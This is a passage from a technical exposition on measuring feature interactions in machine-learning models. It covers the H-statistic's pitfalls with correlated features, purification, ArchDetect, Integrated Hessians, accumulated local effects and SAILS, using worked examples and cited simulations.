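H squares the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, so it cannot show whether two features reinforce each other or substitute for each other. AND and OR have interaction terms of equal size and opposite sign, so they get the same H. Keeping the sign would not be enough to tell the two cases apart, as Oh's comparison of AND and OR showed.

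H also does not measure how much two features overlap in what they reveal about the target. In the previous section, size and location were heavily redundant in one of Model A's towns and synergistic in another. H is zero in both because the price rule is additive. Model B's $H^2$ does change with the town, falling from 0.07 to 0.03 when big houses cluster in good locations and rising to 0.10 when they cluster in bad ones. The model stays the same, so these changes come only from the weight that each kind of house gets in the two sums.

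The three travel-time models, whose two distances are duplicates, are a clearer example. H is zero for the model that uses only the kilometres and for the one that averages the two distances, but positive for the one that takes the square root of their product. If H measured shared information, it would be the same for all three.

Researchers sometimes read H as a measure of shared information. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), a study of magnetic-field designs for fusion devices, introduces it as a measure of "how much information two given features share" in determining an output. The paper then correctly describes H as the variance that the separate effects leave unexplained, and warns that strongly correlated features can make it misleading. A high H for two of the design features would show that the fitted model combines them non-additively. Finding out whether one could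 replace the other requires checking in the data how well each predicts the output without the other.

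## How weak effects and correlated features produce false interactions

A positive H means that the fitted model is not additive at the points where the calculation evaluates it, but the true relationship may still be additive. Such false interactions arise in three ways. First, the joint effect of two irrelevant features can be so small that it is mostly chance fluctuation. Second, the calculation can evaluate the model at combinations of feature values that never occur, where no data constrain its predictions. Third, the training algorithm can represent the curved effect of one feature as an interaction with a correlated feature.

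### Small denominators

H divides the interaction by the pair's own joint effect. Suppose the house-price data also record two irrelevant features: whether the house number is odd, and whether the street name has more than eight letters. A model trained on a limited number of sales picks up small effects of both by chance. Say that each feature alone moves the predicted price by 50 up or down, that their combination moves it by another 100, and that all four combinations are equally common. Then

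$$H^2 = \frac{100^2}{50^2+50^2+100^2} = 0.67$$

For location and size in Model B, $H^2$ is only 0.07, although the interaction there moves the price by 25,000.

Dropping the denominator, as *hstats* allows, fixes this ranking. The unnormalised statistic is

$$\tilde H_{jk} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat F_{jk} - \hat F_j - \hat F_k\big]^2},$$

which is 100 for the irrelevant pair and 25,000 for location and size. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley compared the two versions on the same standard problem that Greenwell and colleagues used, where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. They fitted a random forest to 1,000 simulated rows. Both versions found the real interaction. The normalised one also reported many strong interactions among the five irrelevant features, and most of these disappeared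 without the denominator. Since the forest and the data were the same in both cases, the denominator must have caused the false results.

The unnormalised version can still be misleading. Inglis and colleagues applied it to a boosted tree model that predicts biopsy results from the medical records of 858 patients. The statistic was moderately high for the number of sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners, but their joint partial dependence was a flat surface with no visible interaction. They computed the statistics from 30 randomly chosen patients, so sampling error may explain part of the mismatch. They recommend plotting the partial dependence of high-scoring pairs, which is an easy way to catch such cases.

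A small denominator also distorts the ranking of real interactions. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, proved that H depends on the separate effects of the two features, which cancel in the numerator but remain in the denominator. They simulated 1,000 rows with four features between −1 and 1 and the target

$$x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3+x_1x_2x_3+\text{noise}.$$

They fitted a regression with exactly these terms and repeated the experiment 30 times, so they had no reason to expect false interactions in the model. Here $x_2$ interacts equally with $x_1$ and $x_3$, and H was equal for the two pairs on average. When they cut the separate effect of $x_1$ from 1 to 0.1, H became higher for $x_1$ and $x_2$ than for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The formula explains this, since $H^2$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ rises from 0.14 to 0.25 although the term $x_1x_2$ is unchanged. When they cut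 all four separate effects to 0.1 and doubled the coefficient of $x_1x_2$, H was close to 1 for both pairs and no longer showed that one interaction was twice as strong.

Greenwell's measure made the opposite mistake in the first of these tests and ranked $x_1$ below $x_3$. Because $x_1$ has a separate effect of only 0.1, raising it increases the prediction for some values of $x_2$ and lowers it for others. The measure ignores direction, so it treats these increases and decreases alike.

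### Combinations that never occur

When two features are strongly correlated, many of the rows that partial dependence creates by overwriting one of them resemble nothing in the data. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal, and take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. One model predicts $x_2x_3$ and another predicts $x_2^2$. Both give 1, 0 and 1 on the three rows that occur, so they have the same accuracy on any data from this source. To find the partial dependence at $x_2=1$, the calculation sets $x_2$ to 1 in all three rows:

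| $x_2$ (overwritten) | $x_3$ | Occurs in the data | $x_2x_3$ | $x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 1 |

For the product, the average is 0 at every value of $x_2$ and, by symmetry, at every value of $x_3$. Both single-feature curves are flat, so the whole joint effect counts as interaction and $H^2$ is 1. For the square, the curve for $x_2$ is $x_2^2$ and the curve for $x_3$ is flat. These two curves account for the entire joint effect, so $H^2$ is 0.

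As with the travel-time models, each value correctly describes its own model, but the data cannot show which model is right. The value of 1 is a false interaction if the true relationship is $x_2^2$, and the value of 0 misses a real interaction if it is $x_2x_3$. Mixtures of the two models, $a\,x_2x_3+(1-a)\,x_2^2$, also fit the data perfectly. Their $H^2$ is $a^2$, which is 0.25 for an equal mixture and 4 when $a$ is 2. An analyst could get almost any value of H from models that agree on every row.

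Real features are seldom exact copies, but flexible models are similarly unconstrained wherever data are sparse. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* with GADGET, a method that splits the data into regions where each feature's effect is as consistent as possible. In their simulation, the slope of $x_1$ is 3 when $x_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise, so the right split is on $x_3$. With 1,000 rows, a neural network and partial dependence as the measure of effect, GADGET split on $x_3$ first in all 30 repetitions when the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ was 0, 0.4 or 0.7, but in only 70 percent of them when it was 0.9.

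The network's accuracy did not reveal the problem. At a correlation of 0.9, its mean squared error was 0.104, close to the noise variance of 0.09, which no model can beat on average. When GADGET used accumulated local effects instead, it chose $x_3$ in every repetition. That method changes a feature only slightly, in rows that already have similar values of it, so it rarely queries unrealistic combinations. Partial dependence also led to the right split in 97 percent of repetitions when the network was replaced with an additive model that included the correct interaction terms, probably because such a model's predictions fluctuate less in regions far from the data.

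### Interactions that the training algorithm introduces

A model can learn an interaction that the target lacks, even when it is never queried far from the data. Friedman and Popescu explain that if the target depends nonlinearly on a feature, a model can reproduce that curve from the feature alone or from its interactions with highly correlated features. Both versions fit about equally well, so the learning algorithm may not choose the simpler one.

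A small chance difference in fit can make a decision tree combine two correlated features when only one affects the target. Suppose a tree is learning $x_2^2$ and $x_3$ is nearly a copy of $x_2$. The tree has already separated the low values of $x_2$ and now needs to separate the middle values from the high ones. Because of noise in the sample, a split on $x_3$ would improve the fit by 10.2 and a split on $x_2$ by 10.0. The tree chooses $x_3$, so the resulting rules use both features.

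Friedman and Popescu's remedy is to favour features that the tree has already used higher up on the same path. The algorithm multiplies their improvement $Z_j$ by a number $\kappa$ greater than 1 before comparing the candidates:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \kappa_j Z_j,\qquad \kappa_j = \begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } x_j \text{ already appears on the path}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\kappa$ = 1.05, the split on $x_2$ scores 10.5 and is chosen. A feature with a strong real interaction and an improvement of 14 would still be chosen over $x_2$. Correlated features can still enter the model through other trees or branches, where they do not combine with $x_2$ in one rule. Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest $\kappa$ that does not make predictions worse on held-out data.

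This remedy favors simpler explanations, so it would also suppress a real interaction between two nearly identical features. It applies only to tree-based models, and Friedman and Popescu warn that it is less effective against false interactions caused by forms of dependence other than strong correlation. For those, they rely on the comparison with artificial data mentioned earlier.

A false interaction can also involve a third feature. In another simulation, Herbinger and colleagues used the target

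$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3-2x_1x_2,$$

where $x_3$ equals $x_2$ plus a little random noise and a fourth feature, $x_4$, has no effect. The only interaction is between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but $-2x_1x_3$ is almost the same quantity. They fitted a support vector machine, a flexible model that predicts from similarity to training rows, to 300 or 500 rows. The H-statistic for $x_3$ against all other features was high enough that an analyst could have judged it to interact, depending on the cut-off. It was above zero even for $x_4$. Without a prior test to screen the features, GADGET split on $x_3$ at both sample sizes and sometimes on $x_4$.

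Again, accuracy on new data would not have settled the question. The noise in $x_3$ has a variance of 0.09, so moving half of the interaction from $x_2$ to $x_3$ would add about 0.03 to the mean squared error. The fitted models had test errors of 0.028 and 0.027.

Correlated features can produce false interactions even when their effects are linear. Inglis and colleagues repeated their random forest simulation after replacing $x_5$ with $0.3x_5+0.7x_4$, which raised its correlation with $x_4$ to about 0.92. Both features affect the target linearly, yet even the unnormalised statistic now showed a moderate interaction between them. They attribute this to bias in the partial dependence curves. A forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions can't go beyond the range of those outcomes and tend to be too moderate near the extremes. Inglis and colleagues found that this tendency also caused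 slight false interactions when the features were uncorrelated.

Neural networks can introduce interactions even when features are uncorrelated. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, simulated 50,000 rows from an additive function of independent features. A network with two layers of 512 units had a root mean squared error of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for an additive model trained on the same data. They attribute the gap to the network's layers, which each combine all features and so force in interactions that the function lacks. They then trained an additive model to imitate the network. Its error against the true outcomes was 0.12, so removing the network's interactions slightly improved its predictions.

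Tan and colleagues also showed how a model spreads one feature's effect over a correlated one. In data on bicycle rentals, they doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees and retrained the network. The bump appeared in the estimated effect of temperature, as it should, but also in the estimated effect of "feeling temperature", whose correlation with temperature is 0.988.

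### How correlation changes the measures themselves

Correlation between features affects some interaction measures even when the fitted model is exactly right. In the *REPID* simulation, the researchers restored the original coefficients and raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to about 0.9. The regression still contained the correct interactions, and $x_2$ still interacted equally with $x_1$ and $x_3$. However, H ranked the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_1$ below the one between $x_2$ and $x_3$. An index based on SHAP interaction values, the part of a prediction credited to a pair of features beyond their separate effects, ranked them the other way round. Greenwell's measure correctly ranked them as equal.

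The smaller function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ shows how this happens. Let both features be uniform between −1 and 1, and compare independent features with the extreme case in which they are identical:

| Measure | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| $H^2$ | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Unnormalised H | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Average absolute SHAP interaction value | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Greenwell's measure | 0.33 | 0.33 |

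$H^2$ falls mainly because its denominator, the variance of the joint effect, grows from 0.78 to 1.42 as the separate effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ reinforce each other when the features rise together. Whether $H^2$ rises or falls depends on the signs of the separate effects. For $x_1-x_2+x_1x_2$, the separate effects cancel when the features are identical, and $H^2$ rises from 0.14 to 1.

For this function, Herbinger and colleagues derive the SHAP interaction value as

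$$\Phi_{12} = \tfrac12\big(x_1x_2 + E[X_1X_2]\big).$$

The second term is zero when the features are independent with mean zero and positive when they are positively correlated, so correlation raises the index. Greenwell's measure stays the same because it gives every value of each feature equal weight, however often the values occur together.

Herbinger and colleagues designed their REPID measure to avoid false interactions caused by correlated features. For each row, it varies the feature of interest over a grid of values and records the predictions as a curve. In an additive model, all these curves have the same shape. REPID then splits the rows on the other features to make the curves within each group as similar in shape as possible, and credits each improvement to the feature used for the split. At any grid value, the feature of interest is the same in every row, so its correlation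 with the other features does not enter the calculation.

This protection is limited. Correlation among the other features can still affect the result, and the curves still contain predictions for combinations that never occur, so REPID gives different answers for $x_2x_3$ and $x_2^2$. REPID is also a ratio, and in a test with ten features it occasionally gave high values to a feature that had no effect, probably because the total variation it divides by was small.

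### Decomposing a function when features are dependent

The functional ANOVA formulas given earlier fail when features are dependent. An example is additive Model A in the earlier town where big houses cluster in good locations. Prices, in thousands, average 225. Houses in good locations average 280 and big houses average 290, because many houses in each group have the other advantage too. The formulas therefore give a good location an effect of 55 and a big size an effect of 65. A big house in a good location costs 300, which is 75 above the average, so the formulas give an interaction of 75 − 55 − 65 = −45 even though the model is additive.

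The statistician Giles Hooker proposed a generalised functional ANOVA in 2007 that relaxes the conditions on the terms. Instead of requiring all terms to be uncorrelated, it requires this only when the features of one term are a subset of the features of the other, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. For a pair, the interaction term must average to zero at every value of each feature, with combinations weighted by how common they are:

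$$E[f_{jk}(X_j,X_k)\mid X_j] = 0,\qquad E[f_{jk}(X_j,X_k)\mid X_k] = 0$$

The effects of location and size may still be correlated, as they will be if big houses cluster in good locations. But the interaction is uncorrelated with any function of location alone or size alone, so an additive model could not have explained any of it. For Model A, the interaction is zero in every town.

*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) states that this condition makes the decomposition unique for dependent features. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) adds that the joint distribution must satisfy some mild conditions. These conditions fail when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal. In that case $x_2^2$, $x_3^2$ and $x_2x_3$ are also equal, and no rule based on the data can determine which feature the effect belongs to.

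### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues define the pure interaction effect as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can describe, and show that this matches the generalised decomposition. They also give an algorithm, called purification, that computes it for any model whose predictions are constant within blocks of feature values, as in a tree ensemble. For two features, it works as follows:

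1. Write the interaction term as a table, with a row for each value of one feature and a column for each value of the other.
2. Subtract from each row its weighted average, and add that average to the effect of the row's feature value.
3. Do the same for each column.
4. Repeat until all row and column averages are zero, then move the averages of the one-feature effects into the constant.

Each step moves an amount from one term to another, so the predictions stay the same. If the model has interactions of three or more features, the algorithm starts with the largest and works down.

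Model B's interaction starts as 100 for a big house in a good location and 0 for the other three kinds. In the town where big houses cluster in good locations, the "good" row averages 80, because 80 percent of the houses there are big. Subtracting this average leaves 20 for big houses and −80 for small ones. The column averages are now 16 and −16, and subtracting them gives 4 and −64 in the "good" row and −16 and 16 in the "bad" row. Further passes converge on 10 and −40 in the "good" row and −40 and 10 in the "bad" row. If all four kinds of house are equally common, a single pass gives the ±25 found earlier. Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough with equal weights and that the procedure converges quickly with unequal ones.

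The pure interaction of one unchanged price list therefore depends on the town:

| Town | Good, big | Good, small | Bad, big | Bad, small | Variance | Share of price variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds equally common | +25 | −25 | −25 | +25 | 625 | 7% |
| Big houses mostly in good locations | +10 | −40 | −40 | +10 | 400 | 3% |
| Big houses mostly in bad locations | +40 | −10 | −10 | +40 | 400 | 10% |

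The double difference, 100, is the same in all three towns. Its contribution to the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_{jk}) = \frac{100^2}{\frac{1}{w_1}+\frac{1}{w_2}+\frac{1}{w_3}+\frac{1}{w_4}},$$

where the $w$'s are the shares of the four kinds of house. If any share approaches zero, so does the variance. In a town with no big houses in bad locations, an additive model fits Model B's three remaining prices exactly, by adding 50 for a good location and 200 for a big house. It would predict 350 instead of 250 for a big house in a bad location, but no such house exists.

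If every combination of feature values occurs, however rarely, the data distribution changes the size and shape of the pure interaction but can't create or remove it. If some combinations never occur, a function with an interaction can be additive on all the combinations that do. For example, $x_2x_3$ equals $x_2^2$ when the two features are always equal. Purification weighted by the data then removes the interaction, which is right if the true relationship is $x_2^2$ and wrong if it is $x_2x_3$.

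Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights come from the true distribution of the features, but acknowledge that this distribution is rarely known. They tried equal weights for all combinations, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In a model trained to imitate COMPAS, which estimates the risk of reoffending, the choice of weights noticeably changed the strength of the one-feature effects. In a model of deaths in intensive care, it changed the estimated risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Analysts who report a purified effect therefore need to state the weights they used, and the result may not apply to a population with a different mix of people.

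In a model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude appeared to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification corrected this by moving the effect of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas into the one-feature terms.

Purified terms do not separate synergy from redundancy, however. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined other researchers' simulations of pairs of genetic variants, which tested whether random forests can learn interactions. Each variant has an effect of 1, and the pair has an interaction of −1 in the "redundant" setting and +1 in the "synergistic" one. As with AND and OR, the purified interactions differ only in sign. The one-feature effects differ more, at 0.5 in the redundant setting and 1.5 in the synergistic one. The forests had seemed poor at finding some of these interactions. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that,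 among interactions of equal strength, the forests were better at finding those whose features also had strong effects of their own.

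## Detecting interactions from differences and derivatives of the prediction function

Partial dependence averages predictions before it looks for an interaction, which is why it can hide some interactions and query combinations of values that never occur. An analyst can instead compare four single predictions. Choose two values for each feature, $a$ and $a'$ for one and $b$ and $b'$ for the other, hold all remaining features at some fixed values $c$, called the context, and compute the four-point difference

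$$\Delta = F(a,b,c) - F(a,b',c) - F(a',b,c) + F(a',b',c)$$

This is the double difference that was 100,000 for Model B. If the two features do not interact, $F = u + v$, where $u$ does not depend on the second feature and $v$ does not depend on the first. Each value of $u$ and $v$ then appears in $\Delta$ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $\Delta$ is zero. When the steps are small, dividing $\Delta$ by the product of the step sizes, $(a-a')(b-b')$, approximates the mixed derivative.

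A non-zero $\Delta$ proves that the model contains an interaction, whatever the data look like. A zero does not rule one out, because the interaction may appear only at other points or in other contexts. For example, the earlier function equals $\sin(x_1)+\sin(x_2)$ when $x_1$ is negative and $\sin(x_1)+\sin(2x_2)$ otherwise, so $\Delta$ is zero if both chosen values of $x_1$ are negative. In Friedman's term $15(x_4+0.4)(x_5-0.6)(x_6+0.2)$, the $\Delta$ for $x_4$ and $x_5$ is zero when $x_6$ is −0.2 and large when $x_6$ is 2. Trying every context is rarely possible. With 40 features and two values for each, a single pair has $2^{38}$ contexts, about 275 billion. The methods below differ mainly in which points and contexts they choose.

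### ArchDetect: an input and a baseline

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use two contexts. Their method, ArchDetect, explains one prediction at a time. It needs the input to explain, $x^*$, and a neutral baseline, $x'$, such as a sentence with every word blanked out or an all-black image. Each feature can take its value from the input or from the baseline. ArchDetect computes $\Delta$ for a pair once with all other features set to the input and once with all of them set to the baseline, and averages the squares:

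$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \frac12\left[\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(x^*)}{h_ih_j}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(x')}{h_ih_j}\right)^2\right],\qquad h_i = |x_i^*-x_i'|$$

For the words "very" and "bad" in "not very bad", the first context keeps "not" and the second blanks it out. Most of the predictions needed for one pair are also used for other pairs, so testing every pair among $p$ features takes only $p^2+p+2$ predictions, or 1,642 for 40 features.

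ArchDetect then merges the strongest pairs that share a feature. If it finds the pairs (1,2) and (2,3), it reports the set {1,2,3}. Merging cannot miss a three-way interaction whose pairs are on the list, because an interaction among several features implies an interaction between each pair of them. But it can also put features that do not interact in the same set, as it would with $x_2$ and $x_3$ in $\sin(x_1+x_2)+x_1x_3$.

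ArchDetect's choice of contexts helps when an interaction requires many features at once. Tsang and colleagues built test functions of 40 features, including one that jumps when 20 particular features all have their input values. They scored each method by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a truly interacting pair above a non-interacting one, where guessing gives 0.5. ArchDetect scored 1.0 on all four functions. Five other methods, where they could run, scored between 0.94 and 1.0 on a function made of simple products, but only 0.48 to 0.56 on the functions with jumps. For a pair of the 20 features, a random context gives the other 18 their input values once in 262,144 tries on average, so a method that samples contexts almost always misses the jump. However, the functions were written to suit ArchDetect's contexts, and the comparison does not show that trained models behave like these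 functions.

ArchDetect has the same blind spot. Suppose the output jumps only when three features have their input values and three others have their baseline values. Whichever pair we pick, the jump requires the other four features to be a mixture of input and baseline values. Neither context provides such a mixture, so every $\Delta$ is zero. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures are rare, since a half-blanked sentence has no special meaning. That is plausible for blanked words but less so for a table of patient records, where the baseline might be an average patient and every mixture describes a possible person.

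The sign of $\Delta$ can differ from the direction of the features' effects. In one example from Tsang and colleagues, "bad" and "awful" both make a review more negative, but their four-point difference is positive. Suppose the score is 0 for a blank sentence, −3 with either word and −4 with both. Then $\Delta$ = −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. To show users what the words do, Tsang and colleagues report the total effect, here −4, instead. A positive $\Delta$ between two features that both lower the prediction is a sign that they substitute for each other inside the model. Like H, it does not show whether the features carry the same information about the target.

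### Second derivatives of neural networks

For a smooth model, the steps can shrink to zero. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of a function at one point, and its entries off the diagonal are the mixed derivatives. Neural network software can compute it by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, turn it into one interaction score per feature:

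$$X_i = \sum_{j\neq i} E\left[\left|\frac{\partial^2F(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right|\right]$$

Derivatives depend on the features' units, so all features are first put on a common scale. On simulated loan data with one designed interaction, the scores correctly identified the two interacting features in a network that explained 99 percent of the variance. The scores stayed low for the first 60 rounds of training, while the network was learning a simple one-feature effect, and then rose sharply.

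Many networks pass each internal sum through the function ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is made of flat pieces, and its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the creases. The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ plainly has an interaction. With corner values of −1 and 1, $\Delta$ = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Its Hessian is zero at almost every point. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore replace ReLU after training with a rounded version, SoftPlus:

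$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

This requires no retraining and barely changes the predictions when $\beta$ is large. However, it rounds the function only near the crease. With $\beta$ = 10, the mixed derivative of the example is 2.5 on the crease and below 0.001 where $x_1+x_2$ is 1.

A Hessian taken at the data points can thus miss an interaction that happens between them. Janizek and colleagues show this with a network trained on XOR, whose output is flat around all four data points. Their method, Integrated Hessians, collects second derivatives along the path from a baseline to the input. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which credits each feature with the slopes along that path, multiplied by how far the feature moves. Applying the procedure to its own output gives, for two different features,

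$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The formula $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ equals XOR when both inputs are 0 or 1. With a baseline of (0,0), Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features at (1,1), as it does at (0,0). Integrated Hessians splits each zero at (1,1) into +0.5 for the feature itself and −0.5 for its interaction with the other feature.

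The terms add up to the change in the prediction, which makes them comparable, but how that change is split between separate effects and interaction is a convention. For $F=x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are each a quarter of the product, and the other half counts as separate effects of the two features.

Janizek and colleagues compared sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer rated it positive and showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network rated it negative and mostly picked up negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In a simulation with 10 features and 20 interacting pairs, Integrated Hessians ranked the interactions better than the plain Hessian did. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also beat the sampled Shapley interaction index,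 a game-theoretic method. The main text reports that it did, but a figure caption lists that index as the exception. Integrated Hessians has a clearer advantage in speed when there are many features. It was slower than the other methods with few features, but for 500 features and 1,000 inputs the sampled index would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours.

Images are harder because every pixel is a feature. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, avoid computing most of them by growing sets outwards from a starting pixel:

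1. Divide the image into regions with a segmentation program.
2. Within a region, start from the pixel that Integrated Gradients credits most.
3. Compute the second derivatives between this pixel and all others, which is one row of the Hessian, and keep the pixels above a threshold.
4. Add them to the set until it reaches a maximum size. If it is still too small, continue from the pixel with the strongest interaction.
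5. Repeat in other regions until there are five sets.

A separate step then scores each set by how strongly the output changes along the path from the baseline. They found SoftPlus too noisy for this purpose and used a different smooth substitute for ReLU. On ImageNet photographs and a collection of bird pictures, they report sparser and more faithful importance maps than those from earlier interaction methods. This is evidence that the maps track what drives the classifier, but it doesn't show that the sets are its true interactions. The method thresholds the derivative rather than its absolute value, so it leaves out pairs with strongly negative interactions. It also computes the Hessian only at the image, and the XOR network shows that the Hessian at the input can miss an interaction.

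### Accumulated local effects: small steps inside the data

The steps from a baseline to an input can be long, and the mixed inputs along the way may be unlike anything in the training data. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which the previous section mentioned as an alternative to partial dependence, keep every step short and start it from a real row. Apley (2016) introduced them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. For one feature, the uncentred effect is

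$$\tilde F_j(x_j) = \int_{z_0}^{x_j} E\left[\frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\,X_j=z\right]dz,$$

where $z_0$ lies near the feature's smallest value. In practice no derivative is needed. The program cuts the feature's range into intervals, moves each row to the upper and the lower edge of its own interval, and averages the differences in prediction. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve.

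Averaging the predictions of similar rows would also avoid unrealistic inputs, but it would mix the effects of correlated features. For example, houses in good locations averaged 360 instead of 300 because most of them were big. ALE averages differences in prediction within the same row, so the effects of the row's other features cancel.

For a pair of features, the intervals form a grid. For every row in a cell, the program computes the four-point difference between the cell's corners. It averages these differences within each cell and accumulates the averages across the grid. Subtracting the pair's one-feature effects leaves the interaction. Each row needs four predictions, so 5,000 rows need 20,000 predictions per pair, and all 4,950 pairs of 100 features need 99 million. The pairwise H-statistic needed about 124 billion.

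The models $x_2x_3$ and $x_2^2$ from the previous section show what this changes when features are correlated. Let $x_3$ be a near copy of $x_2$. In the product model, the slope in $x_2$ is $x_3$, which at every real row is almost $x_2$, so the accumulated effect of $x_2$ is $x_2^2/2$. The effect of $x_3$ is $x_3^2/2$ by the same argument, and the interaction that remains is

$$x_2x_3 - \tfrac12x_2^2-\tfrac12x_3^2 = -\tfrac12(x_2-x_3)^2,$$

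which is almost zero wherever there are data. ALE therefore finds practically no interaction in either model, whereas $H^2$ was 1 for the product and 0 for the square. It protects against false interactions from empty regions at a price: if the product is the true relationship, ALE has spread a real interaction over two separate curves.

### SAILS: what kind of interaction

A pairwise ALE surface shows an interaction's shape, but the analyst must already know which pair to plot and then read a contour map. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) start from the same local effects and try to find the interacting features and name the type of interaction. They analyze one feature of interest at a time, here $x_1$.

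1. Cut the range of $x_1$ into intervals. For each row, divide the difference in prediction between the edges of its interval by the interval's width. The result is the slope in $x_1$ at that row.
2. Compare rows within one interval. They have almost the same $x_1$, so if their slopes differ, the cause must be an interaction. For $x_1^3+x_2+0.5x_1x_2$, the slope is $3x_1^2+0.5x_2$, and with $x_1$ fixed only $0.5x_2$ varies.
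3. In each interval, fit an additive model that predicts the slope from the other features, with one smooth curve per feature. A flat curve means no interaction with $x_1$.
4. Test whether each feature's curves are flat and combine the results over the intervals. The next section examines these tests.
5. Compare the curves across intervals to classify the interaction.

In the last step, SAILS classifies an interaction by comparing the slope with respect to $x_1$ across intervals of $x_1$. For the term $2x_1x_2^2$, the slope is $2x_2^2$, which is the same curve in every interval, so SAILS classifies the interaction as linear in $x_1$. For $x_1^2e^{x_3}$, the slope is $2x_1e^{x_3}$. Only the height of this curve changes between intervals, so dividing it by its own value at a reference point gives the same result in each. This type is product-separable, meaning that the interaction is a function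 of one feature times a function of the other. For $\sin(\pi x_1x_4)$, the shape of the curve also changes, so the interaction is neither type. SAILS measures how well a single curve fits all the intervals, before and after the division, and accepts a type when the fit explains at least 90 percent of the variance. Otherwise, it sums the slopes along $x_1$ and draws one curve per interval.

Heiß and colleagues tested this on 1,000 rows with nine features between −1 and 1, repeated 30 times. In their formula, each of the first six features has a linear effect, and $x_1$ also interacts with the other five. Its interactions with $x_2$ and $x_3$ are linear in $x_1$, because $x_1$ multiplies $x_2$ in one term and $e^{x_3}$ in the other. Its interactions with $x_4$ and $x_5$ are product-separable, because $x_1^2$ multiplies $x_4$ and $\log(|x_5|+1)$. Its interaction with $x_6$, the sine of $\pi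 x_1x_6$, is neither linear in $x_1$ nor product-separable. The last three features have no effect. They applied SAILS directly to this formula instead of a trained model so that they would know the right answers.

| Setting | Finding the partners of $x_1$ | Recognising linear interactions | Recognising product-separable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Very few false alarms | Perfect | Perfect |
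| $x_1$ correlated with others, up to 0.85 | Still reliable | Scores slightly lower, types still separated | Not computable for the most correlated partner |
| Independent, with $x_1x_2x_3$ added | Error rates stay low | No visible change | Much worse |
| Independent, with two more complex terms added | Slightly more errors | Scores drop, none accepted in the plotted run | Much worse, none accepted in the plotted run |

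In the correlated setting, SAILS correctly found no interaction for an irrelevant feature whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.85. Its classification of interactions is less accurate because it centres each curve on the rows in its own interval. If $x_2$ rises with $x_1$, the average value of $x_2$ differs between intervals, which shifts the curves up or down. Suppose each curve is $x_2$ before centring and the reference point is −0.8. At $x_2$ = 0.5, the ratio is −0.63 when the interval's average is 0 but −0.08 when it is 0.4, although the interaction has not changed. With strong correlation, there may be no reference point that occurs in every interval.

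Interactions of three or more features break the assumption that the slopes are additive in the other features. Adding such interactions worsened the results even for pairs outside the added terms. SAILS rarely reported a simple form that was not there, so its errors were mostly failures to classify.

Heiß and colleagues suggest using the fit of the additive models to flag higher-order interactions. This would not have worked in their simulations, because the models explained essentially all the variance in the slopes in every setting, including those with higher-order terms. With 19 intervals, each interval contains about 53 rows, and the eight curves together have roughly as many adjustable coefficients as that, so a near-perfect fit is almost guaranteed. Using far more rows, or measuring the fit on rows left out of the fitting, would make it informative.

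Results for trained models are harder to judge because nobody knows which interactions they learned. SAILS often reported interactions between $x_1$ and every other feature in a support vector machine, and it never classified an interaction in a boosted tree model as linear. The latter makes sense because a boosted tree model's predictions change in steps.

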